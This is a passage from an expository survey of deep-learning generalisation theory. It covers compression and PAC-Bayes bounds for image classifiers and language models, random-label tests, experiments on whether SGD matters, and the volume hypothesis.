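| Bound | 16.1% | 22.3% | 135.2% |

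For the smaller network with real labels, the divergence is about 7,400 bits, or one bit for every 63 weights. The square-root formula would give a bound of about 24%. Dziugaite and Roy reached 16.1% with a version of the theorem that is tighter when the training error is low.

With random labels the divergence was 39 times larger than with real labels. That is about 290,000 bits, although listing 55,000 two-class labels takes only 55,000. The method is therefore far from finding the shortest description, and some of the looseness on real labels may have the same cause. The bound also rises with width while the test error stays flat. Dziugaite and Roy suspect that symmetry is part of the cause. Reordering a layer's hidden units leaves the predictions unchanged, so a wide network has a huge number of equivalent weight settings, and their Q covers only the region around one of them.

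These guarantees concern the noisy network's average error, not the error of the network that SGD produced. Newer versions of the theorem narrow this difference a little. Leroux and colleagues describe one that holds for a single set of weights, though still one drawn at random from Q. It uses the value of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) at that draw instead of the average.

Another choice of Q is P restricted to the weights that fit every training label. The divergence is then ln(1/p), where p is the probability that random weights fit the training set. With two classes there are 2ⁿ possible labellings, and their probabilities add up to 1, so for random labels ln(1/p) is on average at least n·ln 2. Zhang and Louis computed a bound of this type for ResNet-50 on 10,000 clothing images in two classes. The bound was informative and rose smoothly as they randomised more labels. To estimate p, however, they had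 to replace the network with an infinitely wide approximation, which does not learn features.

### Compressed image classifiers

In 2018, Sanjeev Arora, Rong Ge and others proposed compressing a trained network and counting the parameters that remained. Norm-based bounds assume that each layer amplifies a disturbance as much as its spectral norm permits. In trained networks, the disturbance mostly fades as it passes through the later layers, so replacing each layer's weights with an approximation that has far fewer parameters changes the output only slightly. The guarantee applies to the compressed network.

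*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) combined a PAC-Bayes bound with a standard procedure that engineers had developed for compressing networks. The resulting bound on ImageNet test error was 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for guessing, and the paper calls its bounds far from tight. It adds that compressing a network with 10% training error and 30% test error to 30 kilobytes, about a tenth of the size achieved, would give a sharp bound. This is consistent with the Occam bound, which would limit that network's test error to about 36%.

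Lotfi and colleagues got much smaller descriptions in 2022 by restricting training from the start. They set the weights to

θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where θ₀ is a random starting point, P is now a fixed random matrix, and training adjusts only the short list w. A random seed is enough to recreate θ₀ and P, so the description only has to contain w. For CIFAR-10, w had 3,500 entries, each rounded to one of seven values. That makes about 2.8 bits per entry and 1.2 kilobytes in all. Trying several settings costs extra bits, but few of them: choosing the best of eight combinations adds three.

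Their bound was 11.6% for MNIST, with a description of 0.4 kilobytes, and 58.2% for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet it was about 94%, only slightly better than guessing. When they shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels, the bound was 100% at every length of w.

For a network compressed to 1.2 kilobytes, the Occam bound allows a gap of about 26 points between training and test error. A test error bound of 58.2% therefore suggests that the compressed network misclassifies roughly a third of its training images. The ordinary Inception network of 2016 classified all of those images correctly and had a test error of 14%.

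Zhang and Louis make this their main objection. They found that the compressed network's training error was large and grew with the training set until it was close to its test error, so much of the bound's value measures how well the compression works. They also found that the divergence barely changed with n. I expect some of that comes from the method itself, because fixing the length of w nearly fixes the length of the description. A constant divergence still gives a gap that shrinks like 1/√n, but it can't reflect how much harder one data set is than another.

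Bounds can be much lower if P is allowed to depend on part of the data. Lotfi and colleagues trained a network on 80% of the CIFAR-10 training set, centred P on the result and used the other 20% to compute a bound of 16.6%. But the bound was best when they did no further training on that 20%. The held-out images then served only as a test set, so the bound didn't explain why the network had learned anything from the first 80%. Lotfi and colleagues therefore argue that only bounds with a P chosen before seeing any of the data can explain learning. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet lowered the CIFAR-10 bound to 35.1% without using CIFAR-10 data to choose P. That bound accounts for everything the network learned from CIFAR-10, but not for what it had already learned from ImageNet.

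### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gives the actual token a probability of 1/8, its loss is 3 bits. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits.

The Occam bound can't be used directly here because the loss has no upper limit, since the model can give the actual token a probability close to zero, and because neighbouring tokens aren't independent. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues limit the loss by mixing a little uniform guessing into every prediction. If guessing makes up a tenth of the mixture, losses lie within a range of about 19 bits, and the gap in the Occam bound is multiplied by that range. They avoid the dependence between tokens by treating each document as one example.

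They trained GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, from scratch in several restricted forms. One lets the weights change only along random directions, as in the image experiments. Another limits the change in each weight matrix to a product of two thin matrices. The table gives losses in bits per token.

| Training | Bound | Measured loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrictions | 12.12 | 10.53 |
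| Thin matrices only | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random directions only | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |

The best bound is within 1.6 bits of the measured loss, but the model it covers often writes ungrammatical text. The ordinary model is far better, but its bound is vacuous.

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens instead of documents as examples. They compared the loss on each token with the loss expected given the preceding text. These differences average out much as independent ones would, even though the tokens depend on each other. With trillions of examples instead of millions, the bound stays usable with a far longer description of the model, so rounding a finished model's weights compresses it enough.

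For Meta's LLaMA2 models, rounded to 2 bits per weight and evaluated on 1.2 trillion tokens, the bounds were 4.28 bits with 7 billion weights, 4.51 with 13 billion and 6.39 with 70 billion. Random guessing would give a loss of 14.97 bits. A rough calculation shows why the largest model has the weakest bound. If losses have a range of 18 bits, the penalty for describing the model is about 1.1 bits for the smallest model and 3.6 for the largest, and this difference is more than the largest model gains by fitting the text better. On that estimate, the smallest model's training loss would be about 3.1 bits.

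To check that the bounds reflect more than word frequencies, Lotfi and colleagues computed them for tables that predict a token from the few tokens before it. The best table used one preceding token and had a bound of 10.5 bits. With four preceding tokens, the table became so long that its bound rose to 22.4 bits, while GPT-2 with the same four tokens had a bound of 7.9 bits. They also trained GPT-2 on number sequences, some following simple formulas and others random. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, the models forgot the random sequences much faster than the formula-based ones, because memorising noise takes up bits that a rule doesn't need.

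The token-based guarantee covers only new continuations of passages in the evaluation text, not new passages. Nobody outside Meta knows exactly what LLaMA2 was trained on, so some of the evaluation text may have been new to the model. The bound is valid either way, but any text that was new to the model effectively served as a test set.

Developers usually increase the training data along with the model. If the numbers of weights per token and bits per weight stay fixed, the penalty in the Occam bound doesn't change with scale. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) prove a bound that uses the variance of the loss as well as its range. They report that larger models have lower loss variance and are harmed less by rounding their weights, so the bound on the generalisation gap gets tighter with scale. Zico Kolter, who had argued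 against uniform convergence in 2019, is a co-author.

### Random labels as a test during training

Every bound so far gets looser as the description it relies on gets longer. *RATT* (2021), by Saurabh Garg and others, avoids this by giving fresh unlabelled images random labels and adding them to the properly labelled training set. If the network, trained as usual, fits the proper labels but not the random ones, one can deduce that it predicts well.

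With two classes, about half of the random labels are wrong. Let E_wrong be the share of wrongly labelled training examples on which the network's prediction differs from the given label. Training on an example should only make the network more likely to reproduce its label, so on new examples with wrong labels, its predictions should differ from the labels at least as often. With two classes, a prediction that differs from a wrong label is correct, so the test error is at most 1 − E_wrong.

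Nobody knows which of the random labels are wrong. The other half are correct, though, and the error on those should be about the same as on the clean examples. The overall error on the random labels is the average of the two, so E_wrong is about 2·E_random − E_clean. Up to a term that shrinks as one adds more randomly labelled examples, this gives

test error ≤ 1 − 2·E_random + E_clean.

If the network gets 2% of the clean examples and 47% of the random ones wrong, its test error is at most about 8%. If it has memorised all the random labels, the bound is 100%. Garg and colleagues therefore rely on stopping training early or regularising, and on networks' tendency, observed earlier by Arpit and colleagues, to fit true labels before false ones. They prove the guarantee for learners that exactly minimise the number of training mistakes and for linear classifiers trained by gradient descent.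 For deep networks, the step about reproducing labels is an assumption, though a very plausible one. On standard image and text tasks, the bound stayed close to the actual error.

This bound can certify that a network generalises if the network hasn't memorised the noise in its training data. It gives no useful guarantee for the networks of 2016, which fitted all their training data, including the noise. It also relies on the order in which networks learn but doesn't explain that order.

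### Why the 2019 result does not rule these bounds out

Nagarajan and Kolter argued that PAC-Bayes bounds inherit the two-sided failure of uniform convergence. Some of these bounds still give good numbers, but for different classifiers from the ones that show the failure. In their linear example of 2019, the trained classifier has a test error near 0 but gets every example in the reversed training set wrong. The Occam bound, with a slightly larger constant, also limits how far training error can exceed test error, so it must allow a gap of nearly 1 for this classifier. That is possible only if the classifier's description takes at least 2.9 bits per training example. The classifier can't be compressed much because it has stored the noise, whereas the version without noise weights can be.

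A uniform bound over a fixed set of networks, chosen without the data, can be non-vacuous in deep learning. One such set contains all the networks that fit into 1.2 kilobytes under the 2022 code. Uniform convergence holds over it with a gap of about 26 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and some of its networks classify photographs far better than chance, although ordinary training doesn't return any of them. Leroux and colleagues therefore overstate the 2019 result when they write that any such bound must be vacuous.

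### Is the mystery gone?

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson, a co-author of the compression papers from 2022 onwards, argues that neural networks are not the only models that can fit noise and still generalise on structured data, and that PAC-Bayes and Occam bounds have long been able to describe this behaviour. In Wilson's view, the key is a soft preference for simplicity, which allows every function but favours the simple ones among those that fit. His example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that gets heavier for higher powers. It can fit pure noise exactly, yet it gives a sensible curve when the data are simple.

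This seems right for the puzzle as people stated it in 2016, because the Occam bound can be small even for a network that can represent any labelling.

This account is harder to accept for the networks people use. The document-based guarantee for GPT-2 covers a model that performs much worse than the one worth using, and the guarantee for the rounded LLaMA2 models applies only to familiar passages. In their 2022 paper, Lotfi and colleagues leave open whether a bound for a compressed network can be extended to the original, and they don't claim that a network has to be compressible to generalise.

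The bounds also take a network's short description as given, and in several of these experiments the network was simple because training was restricted to a few thousand directions. They do not explain why unrestricted training should favour simple functions, and they do not fully account for the effect of model size. On CIFAR-10, the best bound came from a network with only slightly more weights than training images, although larger networks usually predict better. For GPT-2, the larger versions had slightly better bounds than the smallest one, but Lotfi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the mechanism was not clear.

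Still, the finding that 1.2 kilobytes are enough to classify most photographs correctly is a real discovery about photographs. The bounds also change sensibly with the data. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network had a better bound than a perceptron with the same number of weights, but a worse one after Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the pixels. This helps explain why convolution works well on images.

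### Why no formula can be accurate everywhere

Gastpar and colleagues showed that, for overparameterised models, no formula that ignores the learning algorithm can be close to the true test error in every case. They also found a trade-off for formulas that take the algorithm into account, as stability bounds do. If the algorithm predicts well on certain distributions, no such formula can be accurate for it on all of them.

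An algorithm that ignores its data avoids the trade-off, because its training error is a good estimate of its test error on any distribution, but it learns nothing. If an algorithm does learn from few examples, the training set can't show whether its predictions on unseen inputs are right.

The Occam bound holds for every distribution, so it has to be loose on some of them. If the correct labels follow a rule that is long in the chosen code, a learner that outputs that rule will make no mistakes and still get a vacuous bound. Changing the code can shorten that rule, but only by making other rules longer.

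## Whether SGD itself is responsible, 2019 to 2026

A large network has a huge number of weight settings that fit its training data, and some of them predict new data badly. Bounds based on description length can confirm that a setting is good, but they don't explain why training finds it. One popular answer is that SGD's random batches or small downhill steps favour simple solutions. Another is that, because of the architecture, most settings that fit the data also predict well, so almost any method of finding one will do. Since 2019, researchers have tested these answers by changing SGD's starting point, removing its randomness and doing without gradients.

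### Starting from weights that fit random labels

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, changed SGD's starting weights. They made copies of every training image, blanked out some pixels in each copy and gave each copy its own random label. They trained a network on these copies until it fitted the random labels, then trained it on the original images with the true labels. The table gives test accuracies, in per cent, for an 18-layer network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10.

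| Training on the true labels | Usual random start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| With data augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| With weight decay | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| With momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| With all three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

Every network in the table fitted at least 99.99% of the true training labels. So some weights fit the true labels and still get 44% of new images wrong, and plain SGD stops at them if it starts nearby. Making more randomly labelled copies of each image lowered accuracy on new images further. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by up to 40 points.

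Liu and colleagues also measured how far the weights moved, as a multiple of the length of the final weight vector. Plain SGD moved them 0.95 from a random start but only 0.21 from the bad start, apparently just far enough to correct the labels. The bad solution was 0.88 away from the original random start, no farther than the good one. SGD from a random start therefore doesn't seem to find good solutions merely because they are closer.

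With all three additions, the distance from the bad start was 12.4. That is possible only if the starting weights had a norm at least 11 times that of the final weights, which means much of this movement came from the weights shrinking.

Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation matters far more than people had thought, but their table only partly supports this. Momentum alone recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, and people don't usually count it as a regulariser. Plain SGD reached 85% from the usual random start, which agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found in 2016. The experiment does show that SGD has no general ability to escape bad solutions with standard step sizes, though Liu and colleagues note that unusual step sizes might let it escape.

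### Training without randomness

In 2014, Neyshabur and colleagues found almost no difference between SGD and full-batch training, which uses all the examples at every step, but their networks had a single hidden layer. In larger networks, full-batch training usually gave worse results than SGD, and many people concluded that the noise from small batches was essential. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tried to make full-batch training match SGD for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

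| Training | Updates | Accuracy on held-out images, % |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70 |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42 |
| Full batch, longer, with new step sizes | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| The same, with a limit on the gradient's length | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and larger steps | 3,000 | 95.68 |

The first full-batch run made as many passes through the data as SGD but only 1/390 as many updates, so much of its poor result came from slow optimisation. Limiting the gradient's length helped because full-batch training is prone to sudden jumps in the loss.

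The gradient penalty imitates a known side effect of SGD. With step size τ, SGD behaves roughly as if it were minimising

training loss + (τ/4) · (average over batches of ‖gradient on the batch‖²).

Suppose two batches have slopes of +1 and −1 at some value of a weight. The overall slope is zero, so full-batch descent stops there. But the average squared slope is 1, and the penalty pushes the weight towards a value where the individual batches' slopes are smaller. Geiping and colleagues computed the penalty on fixed groups of 32 images. When they added a similar penalty to SGD, its accuracy hardly changed (95.81%), as one would expect if SGD already pushes weights in this direction.

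The training program still cropped and flipped the images at random in these runs. To remove this randomness, Geiping and colleagues made ten altered versions of each image in advance and trained on this fixed set. The full-batch method reached 95.11%, and SGD on the same images reached 95.20%.

This is convincing evidence that deep networks can generalise without random batches. It doesn't show that the optimiser is irrelevant, since the last step of the recipe copies something SGD does. But that step raised accuracy by less than two percentage points, from the 93.85% that full-batch training reached without it.

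### Guessing the weights

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* includes methods less similar to SGD. It compares 11 gradient-based methods and two others on VGG13, a standard convolutional network. All of them generalised far better than a linear model, though not equally well. The paper attributes their good generalisation mainly to the shape of the loss function, which depends on the network and the data.

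The most extreme test removes the optimiser altogether. In *Loss landscapes are all you need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues used a guess-and-check procedure that draws all the weights uniformly at random and redraws them until the network classifies every training example correctly. This procedure is equally likely to return any of the solutions that fit the training data. Even so, they found that it and other gradient-free methods had test accuracy comparable to SGD's when there were few training examples.

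The restriction to small training sets is hard to avoid. If each guess had an independent 50% chance of being right on each example, fitting 20 examples would take about a million guesses and fitting 50 would take about 10¹⁵. Real labels need fewer guesses than that, but nobody could fit 50,000 photographs this way. The experiment shows that gradient descent isn't always necessary, but not whether this holds at the scale of the 2016 experiments.

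### Why simple functions occupy more of the weight space

The idea behind these experiments, as described in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), is that among the weight settings with low training loss, those that generalise well may fill a much larger volume than those that don't. SGD would then be more likely to end up in one of them simply because of that larger volume.

For example, suppose a network has 20 weights, each either 0 or 1, which gives 2²⁰ or about a million settings. Suppose also that it computes the correct rule whenever five of the weights have particular values, because those values switch off the part of the network that contains the other 15. Those 15 can then take any values, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 settings compute the correct rule.

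A setting that is wrong on at least 10% of inputs fits 100 training examples with probability at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.000027. There are at most a million such settings, so on average no more than 28 of them fit. If we pick at random from all the settings that fit, the chance of getting one of these is below about 28/32,768, or 0.09%.

This doesn't change if the network has 200 weights and the correct rule still fixes only five. Both counts are then 2¹⁸⁰ times larger, and their ratio is the same. In general, if a share p of all settings computes the correct rule, a random setting that fits has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a test error of at most

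(ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / n.

For p = 1/32, n = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is 6.5%. The formula matches the description-length bound for networks that make no training mistakes, with log₂(1/p) as the number of bits.

When the labels are random, any given setting matches all 100 two-class labels with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A network with 200 weights may still have around 2¹⁰⁰ settings that fit, but they are only a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ share of the total, and none of them is a correct rule. With this share as p, the formula gives at least 0.69, which is worse than guessing.

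According to *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026), Buzaglo and colleagues turned this reasoning into a theorem about neural networks in 2024. They assumed that each weight takes one of finitely many values, that no labels are wrong, and that some narrow network could have produced all the labels. Under these assumptions, a wider network whose weights are drawn at random from those that fit the data generalises much better than its size would suggest. The learning procedure doesn't need to be given the narrow network or search for it.

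### Continuous weights and wrong labels

*Deep lifts* extends the theorem to weights that can take any value between −M and M. The proof places a small network, with w units in each of d layers, inside a large one with W units in each of D layers. It gives the extra units strongly negative thresholds, so they output zero and the weights on their outgoing connections can take any value. Only about wW weights per layer need to stay near particular values. For w = 10 and W = 1,000, that is 1% of the weights in a layer.

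With continuous weights, the settings that copy the small network exactly have zero volume. Madhow and Wang therefore let each of its weights vary within a narrow interval. How narrow depends on how much the network amplifies small errors from layer to layer, which is why depth enters the result. If the small network matches the true function closely enough, a randomly drawn large network that fits n examples to within a small tolerance will miss that tolerance on a new input with probability of order at most

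w·d·W·D / n,

up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the numbers of inputs and outputs.

This is a large improvement on bounds that count all the weights (about W²D), but it still requires a lot of data. Suppose w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, with three inputs between −1 and 1, M = 1 and a tolerance of one in a million. The theorem's general formula then requires more than 11 million examples, even if the unknown constant is 1, while the network has only about 9 million weights. With 100,000 units per layer, it requires about 1.1 billion examples for 90 billion weights. In this example, then, the guarantee covers overparameterised networks only if they are extremely wide.

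Wrong labels pose a problem for the proof, because the small network that computes the true function no longer fits the training data. Madhow and Wang add a device that corrects it at the affected points. Four ReLU units can produce a narrow bump, which is zero everywhere except close to one training input. With enough bumps, spread over the layers, a fairly small network can fit the wrong labels and still follow the true function almost everywhere else. If m labels are wrong, the limit becomes

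W·(wD + m)·d / n,

again up to logarithms and constants. The bumps exist only in the proof, and the randomly drawn network may fit the wrong labels in some other way.

If 1% of the labels are wrong and W is 1,000, then Wm/n is 10, so the bound is vacuous. It can help only when the share of wrong labels is well below 1/W. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that if this share is constant, their guarantee eventually gets worse as n grows. Still, the theorem shows that a learner forced to fit a few arbitrary labels can generalise without any preference for simple weights.

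### What random sampling leaves out

Madhow and Wang call uniform sampling an unrealistic learning rule, chosen because it isolates the architecture's contribution. SGD differs from a uniform sampler, which has no starting point, because Liu and colleagues' networks reached different solutions depending on their starting weights. The two findings are compatible, since bad solutions may fill so little of the weight space that SGD reaches one only when it starts nearby.

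Other comparisons favour SGD. Madhow and Wang report that Peleg and Hein (2024) found settings where a wider network helped SGD but not random sampling, and that *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) shows gradient methods doing better than random sampling in matrix factorisation, where the model is a product of matrices. Madhow and Wang's own bound grows with W, so it can't explain why wider networks often predict better. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* calls the experiments so far seemingly contradictory, because in one set, networks sampled until they had zero training error generalised poorly.

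The architecture therefore seems to account for part of the preference for simple functions, and in some problems gradient descent strengthens it. How much each contributes in a large image classifier is unknown, because random sampling is impossible there.

### Following the network's outputs

Two works from 2026 try to describe what training does in practice instead of bounding the worst case. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, by Elon Litman and Gabe Guo of Stanford, follows the network's outputs during training. Suppose the outputs on two training examples always have the same gradient g, and the network's errors on them are r₁ and r₂. With the squared loss, a step changes the weights in proportion to (r₁ + r₂)g. The difference r₁ − r₂ doesn't affect the weights, so it can't affect predictions on new data. Litman and Guo call all such directions the reservoir and the rest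 the signal channel. Unlike Arora and colleagues' analysis of very wide networks, theirs allows the gradients to change substantially during training.

Label noise in the reservoir is harmless, but the network never fits it. If the two examples above have labels 1 and −1, the network can never get both right. The 2016 networks fitted all their random labels, so the reservoir can't explain how a network fits noise and still predicts well.

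Litman and Guo handle noise in the signal channel with an argument close to Chatterjee's about gradients that add up. After 10,000 steps of one unit each, pushes in a consistent direction move the weights 10,000 units, while pushes in random directions move them only about 100. The argument works best when every batch is new, because in repeated passes over the same data a wrong label pushes the same way each time. For ordinary training, the theorem needs an extra assumption that replacing two training examples barely changes the relevant part of the gradient, which is a form of stability that training on random labels lacks.

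The paper also proves that, with the squared loss, the change in test predictions over a training run is a linear function of the change in training outputs. In a small experiment, the calculated changes had a correlation of 0.991 with the real ones and a relative error of 16.5%. But the calculation uses gradients recorded during the run, so it can explain a result only after the run.

The theory leads to a new training rule, which updates a weight only if its average gradient in a batch is large compared with the variation between examples. For a batch of 101 examples and a variance of 1, the average has to exceed 0.1. Litman and Guo tested the rule on division modulo 97, where networks typically memorise long before they generalise. A small network reached 95% accuracy on held-out problems after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for a standard optimiser. When they fine-tuned a small language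 model on human preferences, 30% of which had been reversed, accuracy rose from 56.6% to 64.1%. These results suggest that filtering out inconsistent gradients helps, but they are weaker evidence about why ordinary training, which has no such filter, generalises.

### A mechanics of learning

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, by Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and twelve others, proposes a broader programme modelled on physics, called learning mechanics. Its goal is to accurately predict average behaviour, such as the typical test loss, rather than to prove guarantees that hold in every case.

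One of its examples concerns how gradient descent chooses between solutions. Steps of size η overshoot by more and more if the curvature of the loss exceeds 2/η. The same limit appears in the stability bounds for convex losses. When researchers train real networks on all the training examples at once, the largest curvature typically rises to about 2/η, or 200 at a step size of 0.01, and then stays near it. Larger steps therefore keep the network in flatter regions, even without randomness. Simon and colleagues consider this effect stronger than the preference for small gradients that Geiping and colleagues imitated. They list as an open question why flatter regions sometimes lead to better generalisation.

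They also think it likely that training favours simple functions, but say that researchers have made this precise only in very specific settings. They leave open whether deep networks minimise some measure of complexity, and if so, which one. The programme has had more success with quantities that are easier to measure, such as test loss, which falls as a power of the amount of data, the network's size and the computation used. No theory can yet predict the exponents for realistic networks.

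Critics accept that a theory of some aspects of training is likely, but doubt that it will explain deep learning as a whole. They point out that most of the work so far has explained facts already known from experiments. Its clearest practical success is a set of rules for transferring step sizes from small networks to large ones, but researchers can also find such rules by experiment or from simple linear models. Learning mechanics also doesn't try to work out what algorithm a particular network has learned.

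Another objection is that the missing piece is a theory of data. Simon and colleagues report that convolutional networks and transformers, despite their very different architectures, classify images about equally well when trained with the same data, computation and recipe. If so, neither the optimiser nor the exact architecture can be the whole explanation, and regularities shared by natural images must be part of it. Simon and colleagues reply that a theory of learning and a theory of data are both necessary, and they list the theory of data as an open problem.
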